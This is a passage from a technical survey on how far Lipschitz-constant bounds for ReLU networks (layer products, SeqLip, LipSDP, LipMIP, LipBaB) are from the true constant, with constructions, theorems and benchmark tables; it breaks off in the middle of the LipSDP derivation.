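*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* contains a two-neuron example of unlimited slack:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

The network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$ has a layer product of $10^6$. Its true Lipschitz constant is 0, because $y$ is never negative and $z$ is therefore always 0. SeqLip also gives $10^6$, because with one neuron per layer there are no directions to misalign. LipSDP can't give less than $10^6$ either, because its slope conditions allow both ReLUs to have slope 1 everywhere, which would make the output $-10^6x$.

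Researchers call a neuron like $z$ dead. The gradient of the loss with respect to its incoming weights is zero, so training doesn't change those weights unless it includes a separate penalty on them. The layer product still includes them.

Whether a neuron is dead can depend on the values that earlier neurons take. Let $t$ be the output of an earlier neuron, choose two numbers $c_1<c_2$, and consider

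$$z=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(c_2-c_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-c_1)\big).$$

As a function of $t$, this has slope $-\alpha$ between $c_1$ and $c_2$ and slope 0 elsewhere. If $\alpha$ is a million, the network may be extremely steep or completely flat, depending on whether $t$ ever takes a value between $c_1$ and $c_2$.

No efficient algorithm can recognise neurons that no input activates (dead neurons) in every ReLU network unless P = NP. This follows from the proof that the Lipschitz constant of networks with three weight matrices is hard to approximate. The proof applies a final ReLU to an output that may never be positive, so that ReLU may be dead. A certificate for all inputs also cannot leave out a neuron just because it was inactive on every training image, since some other input may activate it.

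### Biases that keep steep regions apart

The layer product and LipSDP do not depend on the biases, but the biases determine where each neuron switches on, and so which neurons are active together. This is why moving one bias raised the Lipschitz constant from 1 for $g$ to 2 for $h$. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* extends this to differences that grow with the number of neurons.

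Take an even number $d$ of neurons, all driven by one input, with output weights that alternate in sign:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(-1)^i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_i).$$

Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt d$, so the product of the layer norms is $d$. If every bias is 1, the terms cancel in pairs and the function is zero. If the biases alternate between 1 and $-1$, half the neurons switch on at $x=-1$ and the other half, which have the opposite sign, switch on at $x=1$. Between those points only the first half is active, and the slope has size $d/2$. A valid bound that uses only the weights is the same for both networks, so it must be at least $d/2$ even for the zero function.

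Similar constructions work for other activations. These are the values for 100 hidden neurons:

| Activation | Biases | Layer product | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | all equal to 1 | 100 | 0 |
| ReLU | alternating 1 and −1 | 100 | 50 |
| tanh | equal within each cancelling pair | 100 | 0 |
| tanh | 1 apart within each pair | 100 | at least 29 |
| sine | all 0 | 100 | 100 |
| sine | successive multiples of π | 100 | 0 |

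When the sine network's biases are 0, all the sine waves are steepest at the same places, so the layer product is exact. Shifting every other wave by half a period cancels the whole function, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. A bound computed from the weights alone can't be below 100 in either case, because the weights are the same.

Replacing each biased sine with a sine and a cosine removes this ambiguity, because

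$$\sin(x+b)=\cos b\,\sin x+\sin b\,\cos x .$$

The bias becomes part of the weights. When the waves cancel, the combined weights are zero, and so is the layer product.

These constructions need many neurons driven by few inputs. In a first layer with 100 neurons and 784 inputs, for almost any weights and any biases, some input produces each combination of active and inactive neurons. If the bound covers all inputs, first-layer biases therefore can't keep those neurons from being active together, although the input that activates them may look nothing like an image. Biases matter more in later layers, where the incoming values are outputs of earlier ReLUs and can't vary freely. The constructions also depend on exact cancellation between copies of the same neuron, so they don't show how much slack biases cause in a trained network.

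For ReLU networks, deleting all the biases can lower the true constant but never raise it. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* contains a short proof. Let $f_0$ be the network $f$ without its biases. Very far from the origin the biases hardly matter, and

$$\lim_{R\to\infty}\frac{f(Rx)}{R}=f_0(x).$$

The average slope of $f(Rx)/R$ between two points is also an average slope of $f$, so $f$ reaches or approaches every slope of $f_0$. A search on the bias-free network therefore gives a valid lower bound for the original and needs to cover only directions from the origin. Removing the bias from $h$ gives $g$, where this search finds 1, but the true constant of $h$ is 2.

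### Scaling between layers

ReLU has the property that $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda t)=\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for every positive $\lambda$. We can therefore divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$, multiply its outgoing weights by $\lambda$, and leave the function unchanged. The layer product, however, may change a great deal. The ramp can also have the form

$$f(x)=1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.001x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01).$$

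Its weight matrices are now the column $(0.001,1)$ and the row $(1000,-1)$, with spectral norms of about 1 and 1,000. The layer product has risen from 2 to about 1,000, although the function is the same. The unscaled neuron keeps the first norm near 1, so the small weight there doesn't offset the large one in the next layer. The bound grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* states the general theorem that every ReLU network has an equivalent network with an arbitrarily large layer product.

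LipSDP-Neuron, a variant of LipSDP, can compensate for the rescaling because it weights each neuron's slope condition separately. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight for a whole layer, so it can't adjust to neurons with different scales.

The same freedom can also lower the bound. For a network with three weight matrices, choose positive diagonal matrices $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$, with one scaling factor per hidden neuron, to minimise

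$$\|M_3\Lambda_2\|_2\;\|\Lambda_2^{-1}M_2\Lambda_1\|_2\;\|\Lambda_1^{-1}M_1\|_2 .$$

The result is a valid upper bound for any activation whose slope lies between $-1$ and 1, even when rescaling would change the function. At any input, the activation slopes form a diagonal matrix $D$. Diagonal matrices commute, so $\Lambda^{-1}D\Lambda=D$, and inserting the scaling factors leaves the Jacobian unchanged.

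Kuang, Xu and their co-authors tried this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, trained to at least 97% test accuracy. They used a standard optimiser to search for the best values of the 200 scaling factors. For comparison, they ran ECLipsE, a semidefinite method that solves a small optimisation problem for each layer instead of one large problem.

| Method | Upper bound | Time |
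|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 26.78 | |
| Layer product after the best rescaling found | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

ECLipsE's bound of 17.88 proves that the original layer product is at least 1.5 times too high. Rescaling lowers the product by a factor of 1.22, which is about half of ECLipsE's improvement on a logarithmic scale, and takes about a ninth of the time. Bad scaling can inflate a bound without limit, but its effect in this network was modest. The comparison includes no lower bound, so ECLipsE's bound may also be well above the true constant.

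### Networks with random weights

Researchers can calculate slack for whole families of networks when the weights are random. He initialisation, a common way to set a ReLU network's weights before training, draws them independently from a Gaussian with mean 0. The variance is $2/N$ for weights between two hidden layers of $N$ neurons.

When one such layer is applied to a fixed vector $x$, each of its $N$ outputs before the ReLU has variance $2\|x\|^2/N$, so the squared length of the output vector is $2\|x\|^2$ on average. The ReLU then sets about half the outputs to zero, which reduces the average squared length to $\|x\|^2$, so the typical gain is about 1.

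The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch any vector, relative to the vector's length. An $N\times N$ matrix with standard Gaussian entries has a spectral norm of about $2\sqrt N$, and multiplying by the standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$ gives $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83. The product of the spectral norms of ten such layers is about 33,000, although a typical vector leaves the tenth layer about as long as it entered the first. A factor of 2 per layer arises because the matrix stretches its best direction twice as much as a typical one. The remaining $\sqrt2$ arises because the spectral norm doesn't account for the neurons that are switched off.

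Scaman and Virmaux's formula can't explain this slack. A wide Gaussian matrix has many singular values close to its largest, so $r_k$ is near 1 and the formula guarantees no slack. Comparing the layer product with a typical gain can't explain it either, because the Lipschitz constant is the largest gain over all inputs and directions.

*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds on that worst case for networks with $d$ inputs, one output and Euclidean distances. The hidden weights, including those in the first layer, have variance $2/N$, and the output weights have variance 1. This scaling produces the factors of $\sqrt d$ below. Under the usual He scaling, every result would be divided by $\sqrt d$, up to a constant factor.

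With one hidden layer, the true constant is within a constant factor of $\sqrt d$ with high probability when the number of inputs $d$ and the number of neurons $N$ are both large. The factor doesn't depend on $d$, $N$ or the biases, which can have any distribution. The layer product grows with the width, and standard estimates for Gaussian matrices put it near $\sqrt2(\sqrt N+\sqrt d)$. With 100 times as many neurons as inputs, that is about $16\sqrt d$. Widening the network raises the layer product without making the function much steeper, because the output weights form a vector of length about $\sqrt N$ that mostly points in directions the hidden layer can't produce at any one input.

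For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues leave a larger range. If $L$ now stands for the number of hidden layers, the true constant is at least $\sqrt d/4$ with high probability, provided that the biases have symmetric distributions and the width is at least a fixed multiple of $dL^2$. The upper bound on its average, which requires $N>d+2$, is

$$C\,(2\sqrt2)^L\sqrt L\,\sqrt{\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}}\,\sqrt d ,$$

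where $C$ is an absolute constant. For a fixed number of layers, the two bounds differ by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the width. The dependence on depth is much worse. The factor $(2\sqrt2)^L$ grows as fast as the layer product and reaches 33,000 at ten layers. These bounds couldn't rule out that deep random networks really are that steep.

*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* settles the question for wide networks without biases. With high probability, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant lies between two absolute multiples of

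$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} .$$

Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this expression by a factor of 1.8. The paper also shows that, if the network is wide enough, the map from the input to the last hidden layer has a Lipschitz constant below a fixed number that doesn't depend on depth. The layer product of the same map grows by a factor of 2.83 with each extra layer, so its slack grows exponentially with depth.

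The logarithm comes from the number of substantially different slopes the network can have. With the hidden layers fixed, the slope in one direction is the product of the random output weights with a vector of roughly fixed length, so at each input it behaves like one draw from a Gaussian distribution. Moving the input by about $1/L$ changes that vector enough to give a nearly independent draw. The sphere of input directions has room for roughly $L^d$ points at that spacing, and the largest of $m$ independent Gaussian draws is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. Substituting $m=L^d$ gives a value of order $\sqrt{d\ln L}$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggested using slopes between pairs of points for the lower bound and drafted the proof, which the human authors checked and rewrote.

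In a deep random network, the slope at a single input is within a logarithmic factor of the true Lipschitz constant when input changes are measured in Euclidean distance, so almost all of a large gap is slack in the upper bound. When they are measured in $\ell_1$, the slope at a fixed point is of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$, while the true constant is still of order $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$. For $d = 784$ inputs and $L = 10$ hidden layers, these expressions are about 2.6 and 51, ignoring absolute constants. A single random point therefore gives a poor lower bound in $\ell_1$, and the lower bound's shortfall may be large as well.

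The theorem applies only to extremely wide networks. Each layer's width must be at least a fixed multiple of $dL^6\ln(eL)$. For 784 inputs and ten layers, this is the same multiple of 2.6 billion neurons. The gap between the bounds is also larger for networks with biases. For common symmetric bias distributions such as the Gaussian, the upper bound is of order $\sqrt d(\sqrt L+\sqrt{\ln N})$. It may exceed the lower bound by a factor that grows with depth, though no longer exponentially.

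### From random to trained weights

Training breaks the independence that these proofs rely on, because the update to each layer depends on all the others. If training aligns the top singular directions of neighbouring layers, the slack may shrink. If it makes one singular value in each layer dominate without aligning the layers, the slack may grow towards the factor of $\pi$ per ReLU layer. The theorems don't determine which effect is stronger.

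In lazy training, a very wide network can fit its data through tiny changes to many weights. *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (Evangelidis and Krahmer, 2026) proves upper bounds on the local constant that don't increase with width, both at random initialisation and throughout lazy training. But the theorem requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and the bound still grows exponentially with depth. It therefore can't show whether a deep network remains as flat after training as the random-weight theorem proves it to be at the start. Neither result limits the slack for a ReLU network whose weights have moved far from their starting values.

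## Small networks whose true constant is known

The theorems give little information about trained ReLU networks, but a computer can find the true Lipschitz constant of a small one. Researchers can then measure separately how far each upper bound is above that constant and how far the lower bound from each search is below it.

### An exact answer from integer programming

Jordan and Dimakis wrote a program called LipMIP that turns the problem into a mixed-integer program. A solver for such programs maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. LipMIP gives each ReLU one such variable $a$, which is 1 if the ReLU is on. If the ReLU's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, these inequalities tie $a$ to the sign of $z$:

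$$l\,(1-a)\le z\le u\,a .$$

The forward pass needs the ReLU's output, $az$. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient from the last layer back to the first, needs $ay$, where $y$ is the derivative that arrives from the layer above. These products aren't linear, but four linear inequalities can replace each one because $a$ is 0 or 1. For $p=ay$ with $y$ between $l'\le0$ and $u'\ge0$, they are

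$$y-u'(1-a)\le p\le y-l'(1-a),\qquad l'a\le p\le u'a .$$

The constraints force $p=y$ if $a=1$ and $p=0$ if $a=0$. The same variable $a$ appears in both passes, so the solver can only combine ReLU slopes that occur together at some input. The layer product and LipSDP do not have this restriction.

When the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the input change, the quantity to maximise is the sum of the absolute derivatives. Each absolute value adds a 0-or-1 variable unless the derivative's sign is certain. LipMIP also handles $\ell_1$, but not Euclidean length, which isn't piecewise linear. The region must be bounded because LipMIP computes each ReLU's input range, from $l$ to $u$, by propagating the region's limits through the network. A ReLU whose range lies entirely on one side of zero never switches within the region, so it needs no 0-or-1 variable.

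LipMIP is exact for almost all weights and biases, but not for $g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. At $x=0$ both ReLUs receive 0, so the inequalities allow both to be on, and LipMIP returns 2 instead of the true constant, 1. Shifting a bias so that the two kinks no longer coincide removes the error.

The solver tries both values of one variable at a time and lets the undecided ones take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an upper bound for every open case, and the largest of these is valid for the whole problem, so the solver can stop early with a certified bound. Jordan and Dimakis tested this on networks trained on synthetic data, whose true constants averaged 446. The linear relaxation, LipLP, lets all the variables be fractional and gave 2,088 in 0.03 seconds. Stopping when the upper bound was within a factor of two of the largest slope found gave 742 after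 15 seconds, and stopping when it was within 10% gave 485 after 51 seconds. The exact answer took 60 seconds, so stopping early saved much time only when the bound was loose.

On larger networks, the upper bound LipMIP gives before it finishes can be useless. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) reports tests on fully connected networks with 16 inputs. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, LipMIP finished in 16 seconds. With 64, it hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds, and its upper bound was 103, looser than the layer product of 33.

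### Splitting the input region

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) instead uses branch and bound on the inputs. For a given region, it determines which ReLUs are always on, always off or may switch. A ReLU that may switch gets the slope interval $[0,1]$. Multiplying these intervals through the layers gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. The program takes the largest absolute value in each range, and the norm of the resulting matrix is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in that region.

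It then picks the region with the largest bound, splits it along the boundary where one undecided ReLU switches, and computes new bounds for both parts. Once a region has no undecided ReLUs, the network is linear there and the bound is exact. If no other region has a larger bound, its bound is the Lipschitz constant.

For $g$, both ReLU slopes start as $[0,1]$, which gives a bound of 2. After a cut at $x=0$, only one ReLU is on in each half, so $g$ has slope 1 in both halves and the search ends with the correct constant, 1. A network with $p$ linear pieces needs at most $2p-1$ regions, and usually far fewer, because the program discards any region whose bound is below a slope it has already found.

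LipBaB works for every $\ell_p$ norm and can also compute the constant over all inputs. On a network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, its first Euclidean bound, after 0.2 seconds, was 139.8, and 79 seconds later it reached the exact value of 19.5. Because of rounding errors, the linear solver may treat an empty region as feasible, which can make the reported constant too high.

Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, extends the method to any continuous piecewise linear network. This includes networks with max-pooling and networks with MaxMin, an activation that sorts neurons in pairs instead of switching them off. These are among the larger ReLU networks that each program has solved:

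| Program | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 784 | 60 | $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 | 69 seconds on average |
| LipBaB | 10 | 90 | cube with side 0.1 | 56 to 79 seconds |
| ExLipBaB | 13 | 44 | all inputs | 10.9 hours |

The time needed to compute the exact constant depends on how many linear pieces the region contains, so the number of neurons predicts it poorly. For a MaxMin network with 11 inputs and 48 hidden neurons, Splittgerber's program took six minutes to find a constant of 4.23 over the whole input space, and five seconds to find 3.32 over the cube $[-0.1,0.1]^{11}$. On a ReLU network of the same shape, it had not finished after 12 hours.

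Better algorithms are unlikely to remove this limit. Das and colleagues point out that, for networks with one hidden layer, the known hardness results match the running time of enumerating every piece, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An exact method can still be fast on a particular network if it discards most of the pieces.

Some upper bounds can be proved exact. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use a semidefinite program to bound how far the output of a network with one hidden layer can move when the input stays within a given distance of a chosen point. If the matrix that solves the dual problem meets a rank condition, the bound is exact, and the input that moves the output farthest can be computed from the matrix. Otherwise, the bound may or may not be exact. The program becomes too large to solve for networks with hundreds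 of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that has the same outputs near the chosen point.

### Seven estimates against the truth

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of seven other methods. They trained 20 networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons to tell the MNIST digits 1 and 7 apart, and evaluated each over 20 randomly centred $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 0.1. They also trained 20 networks on synthetic data, with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons, and evaluated them over the unit cube. All errors below are averages for the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

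| Method | MNIST error | MNIST time (s) | Synthetic error | Synthetic time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest of 1,000 random slopes | −42% | 0.33 | −33% | 0.30 |
| CLEVER | −37% | 20.6 | +28% | 1.8 |
| LipMIP | 0 | 69.2 | 0 | 38.8 |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.23 | +362% | 0.03 |
| FastLip | +63% | 0.002 | +388% | 0.001 |
| LipSDP | +114% | 20.6 | +39% | 2.7 |
| SeqLip | +120% | 0.02 | +99% | 0.02 |
| Layer product | +213% | under 0.001 | +997% | under 0.001 |

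FastLip multiplies ranges of possible slopes through the layers, much like LipBaB's first step.

The layer product is about 3 times the true constant on MNIST and 11 times on the synthetic data. The random search is too low by a factor of 1.7 on MNIST and 1.5 on the synthetic data. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from the layer product being too high. On MNIST, LipLP is 1.4 times the true constant, so using it instead of the layer product leaves the random search responsible for more of the gap.

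Sampling more random points would help little. CLEVER extrapolates upwards from 512,000 points, but on MNIST its estimate averages 63% of the true constant, compared with 58% for the best of 1,000 random points. On the synthetic networks CLEVER overestimates the constant, so its error has no consistent sign.

### Why LipSDP changes places

LipSDP does worse than LipLP and FastLip on MNIST, but far better on the synthetic data. Much of the reversal arises because LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant over all inputs, while the table measures an $\ell_\infty$ constant over a limited region.

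Converting to $\ell_\infty$ multiplies the bounds from LipSDP, SeqLip and the layer product by $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for MNIST and 3.2 for ten inputs. The conversion is exact only if all the entries of the gradient have the same absolute value. On MNIST, LipSDP's converted bound is only 2.1 times the true constant, so the conversion loosened it by at most that factor, much less than 28.

LipLP and FastLip give bounds that depend on the input region. In a ball of radius 0.1, many ReLUs can't switch, so few slopes are uncertain. Over the whole unit cube, many more can switch, and the uncertainty multiplies from layer to layer. LipSDP gives the same bound for either region, so it is at a disadvantage only when the region is small.

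In an appendix, Jordan and Dimakis repeat the comparison for the $\ell_1$ norm and report an error of +16,147% for LipSDP on MNIST. By their description, they multiplied by $\sqrt d = 28$ here too, but $\ell_1$ needs no factor because the largest entry of a gradient can't exceed its Euclidean length. Without that factor, the error would be about +480%. The bound would still be loose, but most of the reported error comes from the conversion.

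### The same norm and the same region

Splittgerber's experiments are a fairer test of LipSDP because they use the Euclidean norm throughout and cover all inputs. The networks predict the age of abalone, the quality of wine and the demand for rental bikes.

| Data and hidden neurons | Activation | Layer product | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 32 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 |
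| Abalone, 32 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 |
| Wine, 24 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Wine, 24 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 |
| Wine, 48 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 |
| Bikes, 44 | ReLU | 30,848 | no valid bound | 10,802 |

LipSDP gave a usable bound in five cases. In four of them the bound is within 11% of the true constant, and in the fifth it is too high by a factor of 2. The layer product is 1.3 to 3.4 times the true constant. All these networks have only two or three hidden layers.

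The missing entry also matters for other papers. LipSDP-Network, the LipSDP variant with the most freedom, returned 5,895 for the bike network, below the true constant of 10,802. For the small wine network it returned 1.30, below the true 1.74. Splittgerber calls the 1.30 implausible, so the table shows the LipSDP-Neuron value for that network.

The ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01)$ shows that the fault lies in the method. LipSDP-Network adds a condition for each pair of neurons: the difference between their outputs may not exceed the difference between their inputs. This is true at any single input, but LipSDP-Network applies it to the changes between two inputs. On the ramp, both ReLUs receive the same change $\Delta$. If their outputs change by $a$ and $b$, the condition becomes

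$$(a-b)^2\le(\Delta-\Delta)(a-b)=0 .$$

One ReLU can be on while the other is off, so $a$ and $b$ can differ. If the method assumed they were equal, the output could never change, and the method would "certify" a constant of 0 for a function whose constant is 1.

Jordan and Dimakis used LipSDP-Network, which relies on a faulty condition, so their LipSDP figures aren't certified bounds, even though the averages lie above the true values. Splittgerber's 11.22 on the abalone ReLU network is very close to the true value but isn't certified, for the same reason. LipSDP-Neuron doesn't use the faulty condition.

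### Two inputs, where a grid nearly gives the truth

With only two inputs, a fine grid can replace the exact algorithms. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on 15,000 points from a smooth random function and used a grid search as their reference for the true constant.

They wanted to test SeqLip, which reduces the layer product's slack from misaligned layers. It starts from the singular value decomposition $M_i=U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top$ of each weight matrix, where $\Sigma_i$ holds the stretching factors and $U_i$ and $V_i$ the directions. It shares each middle layer's $\Sigma_i$ equally between the ReLU layers on either side, and finds the worst slopes for each ReLU layer separately:

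$$\text{SeqLip}=\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\ \max_{\sigma\in[0,1]^{n_i}}\big\|\tilde\Sigma_{i+1}V_{i+1}^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,U_i\tilde\Sigma_i\big\|_2 .$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma_i$ is $\Sigma_i^{1/2}$ for the middle layers and $\Sigma_i$ for the first and last. With 20 neurons, each maximum is over about a million on-off patterns, which a computer can check one by one. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the worst slopes by gradient ascent. If the ascent stops short of the maximum, the result may be too low to be a certified bound, so Jordan and Dimakis list SeqLip as a heuristic.

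| Layers | Layer product | SeqLip | Grid search | Steepest data point | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 4.36 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 6.77 | 5.80 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 5.40 | 5.27 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 5.77 |

As depth increases from four layers to ten, the layer product's slack grows from 5 to about 1,100 and SeqLip's from 3 to about 140, while the shortfall of the data points stays between 1.05 and 1.7. At ten layers, the gap ratio between the layer product and the steepest data point is about 1,900, nearly all of it slack.

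At three of the four depths, simulated annealing does worse than checking the data. At ten layers, it finds a slope only a third as large as the one the grid finds, even though it has just two coordinates to search. Scaman and Virmaux suspect that it gets stuck in local maxima.

The grid result is only a lower bound. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* includes deep networks that divide a single input's range into exponentially many pieces, and a grid can miss pieces that fall between its points. But the upper bound for the ten-layer network would be tight only if the network had a slope more than a thousand times steeper than any found on the grid.

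Grids become unreliable with a few more inputs. Splittgerber evaluated slopes at five million grid points for two of the wine networks, which have 11 inputs, so the grid had only about four values per input. For the ReLU network with 24 hidden neurons, the steepest slope found was 1.68, close to the true constant of 1.74. For the MaxMin network with 48 hidden neurons, it was 1.63, which underestimates the true constant of 4.23 by more than 60%.

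SeqLip's remaining slack comes partly from choosing the slopes of each ReLU layer separately. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on 1,000 random networks with 16 hidden neurons. These networks have only 65,536 on-off patterns each, so they could find the worst pattern for the whole network at once. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the bound from that pattern averaged 14% of the layer product, while their version of SeqLip averaged 33%. The worst pattern may not occur at any input, so even the smaller bound can exceed the true constant.

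### Networks that compute $x^2$

Another way to know the true constant is to choose the weights by hand. Pintore and Després use networks that approximate $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The building block is a hat function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

$$t(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x).$$

Let $t_r$ be the result of applying $t$ repeatedly, $r$ times in all. It is a zigzag with slopes of $\pm2^r$. The network adds up $\ell$ of these zigzags with shrinking weights:

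$$x^2\approx x-\sum_{r=1}^{\ell}\frac{t_r(x)}{4^r}.$$

Near $x=1$ every zigzag is falling, so their contributions add up and the slope is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+2^{-\ell}=2-2^{-\ell}$. This is the network's Lipschitz constant.

| Zigzags, $\ell$ | True constant | Layer product | SeqLip version | $K_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 9 | 3.65 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 129 | 12.5 | 1.94 |
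| 6 | 1.98 | 2,049 | 49.2 | 1.98 |

The layer product roughly quadruples with each extra layer, while the function hardly changes. The bound $K_4$, which Pintore and Després propose for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, equals the true constant in every row. They write each ReLU's slope as $\tfrac12(1+z)$, with $z$ between $-1$ and 1, multiply out the product of all the layers, and only then take absolute values. In the terms where a ReLU contributes only the constant $\tfrac12$, the weight matrices on either side of it multiply directly and can cancel.

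On the ramp, the input weights are $(1,1)$ and the output weights are $(1,-1)$. Their direct product is 0 and the product of their absolute values is 2, so $K_4$ is $\tfrac12(0+2)=1$, which is exact. For the identity $g$, both sets of weights are $(1,-1)$, so $K_4$ is $\tfrac12(2+2)=2$, no better than the layer product. The bound can't be tighter here because it ignores biases.

Whether $K_4$ is exact for $x^2$ also depends on how the hat is written. $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$ is the same function on the same interval, but with this version $K_4$ is no longer exact and grows linearly with depth, while the layer product still grows exponentially. The number of terms in $K_4$ doubles with each layer, which limits it to networks of moderate depth.

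### The true constant during training

Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the true constant during training. They trained networks with two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 neurons on 256 synthetic points, and ran LipMIP over the unit square every 25 epochs. The constant rose, and the other methods' absolute errors grew relative to it. A method that looks accurate on an untrained network may therefore be much less accurate after training.

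Jordan and Dimakis then compared several ways of keeping the constant down. Weight decay, a standard technique that adds the squared weights to the loss, made the constant higher than it was with no penalty. This may be because the penalty limits the size of the weights but not how well the layers' directions line up. They also chose the penalty's strength so that training accuracy wouldn't suffer. A much stronger penalty would eventually push the constant toward 0, its value when all the weights are zero.

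The lowest constant came from adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every coordinate of each training example by 0.1 in whichever direction increases the loss. FGSM limits the size of this change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Jordan and Dimakis measured the constant in the same norm, so the comparison suited FGSM. The experiment covers one dataset and one architecture, and the effect of weight decay in particular may not hold elsewhere.

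### From dozens of neurons to millions

Jordan and Dimakis hope that researchers will check new estimators against exact values on small networks and extrapolate the accuracy to larger ones. Such checks work well for refuting a method, since a single network with 24 hidden neurons was enough to refute LipSDP-Network. Extrapolating an error is much riskier, because LipLP's error is nine times larger on the synthetic networks than on the MNIST networks, although both have three hidden layers of similar width.

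The networks with known constants are also not a random sample. Exact programs finish when a region contains few linear pieces or when most pieces are easy to discard, and the comparison leaves out networks on which the programs run out of time. If the bounds are looser on networks with many pieces, the published slack is smaller than the slack on networks in general.

The exact constant is already too hard to compute for ordinary image classifiers. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* reports that, in MNIST tests with a time limit of one to two minutes, neither LipMIP nor LipBaB returned an upper bound for a four-layer convolutional network. For a three-layer fully connected network, the bound LipMIP had reached when time ran out averaged 14,219, more than four times the layer product and 36 times the best bound in the comparison.

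The evidence on how loose upper bounds are generalizes to large classifiers better than the evidence on how far searches fall short of the true constant. The product of layer norms becomes looser with depth in the trained two-input networks, the hand-built $x^2$ networks and the theorems on random weights, so it would be surprising if deep image classifiers were an exception. The shortfall of searches is harder to predict because it was below a factor of 2 for data points in two dimensions but up to 2.6 for a grid in 11 dimensions, and no exact constant is known for a full-sized classifier with hundreds of inputs.

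## Semidefinite and polynomial bounds compared with sampled slopes

For a classifier with hundreds of inputs, the best available substitute for the exact Lipschitz constant is a tight upper bound from convex optimisation together with the steepest slope among many sampled points. If the two are close, both are nearly exact. On one heavily pruned MNIST network, the upper bound was 1.05 times the steepest sampled slope. On other networks with one or two hidden layers, the best upper bounds were 1.3 to 3.3 times the steepest sampled slope. For networks with up to 100 layers, the main comparisons are only between upper bounds.

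### How LipSDP turns slopes into a bound

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which automates the argument that gave an exact bound for the ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01)$. In that argument, a few slope conditions added up to an expression that can't be negative.

Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=M_2\,\phi(M_1x+b)$, and two inputs that differ by $\Delta$. The inputs to neuron $i$ then differ by $v_i$, the $i$-th entry of $M_1\Delta$. Call the difference between its outputs $a_i$. If the slope of $\phi$ between any two points lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

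$$(a_i-\alpha v_i)(\beta v_i-a_i)\ge0 .$$

For ReLU and tanh, $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, so the condition becomes $a_i(v_i-a_i)\ge0$. The bias $b$ has dropped out.

LipSDP looks for the smallest $\rho$ such that the output change $M_2a$ always satisfies $\|M_2a\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta\|^2$. It gives each neuron a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ and requires that, for every $\Delta$ and every $a$,

$$\rho\|\Delta\|^2-\|M_2a\|^2\ \ge\ 2\sum_i\lambda_i\,a_i(v_i-a_i).$$

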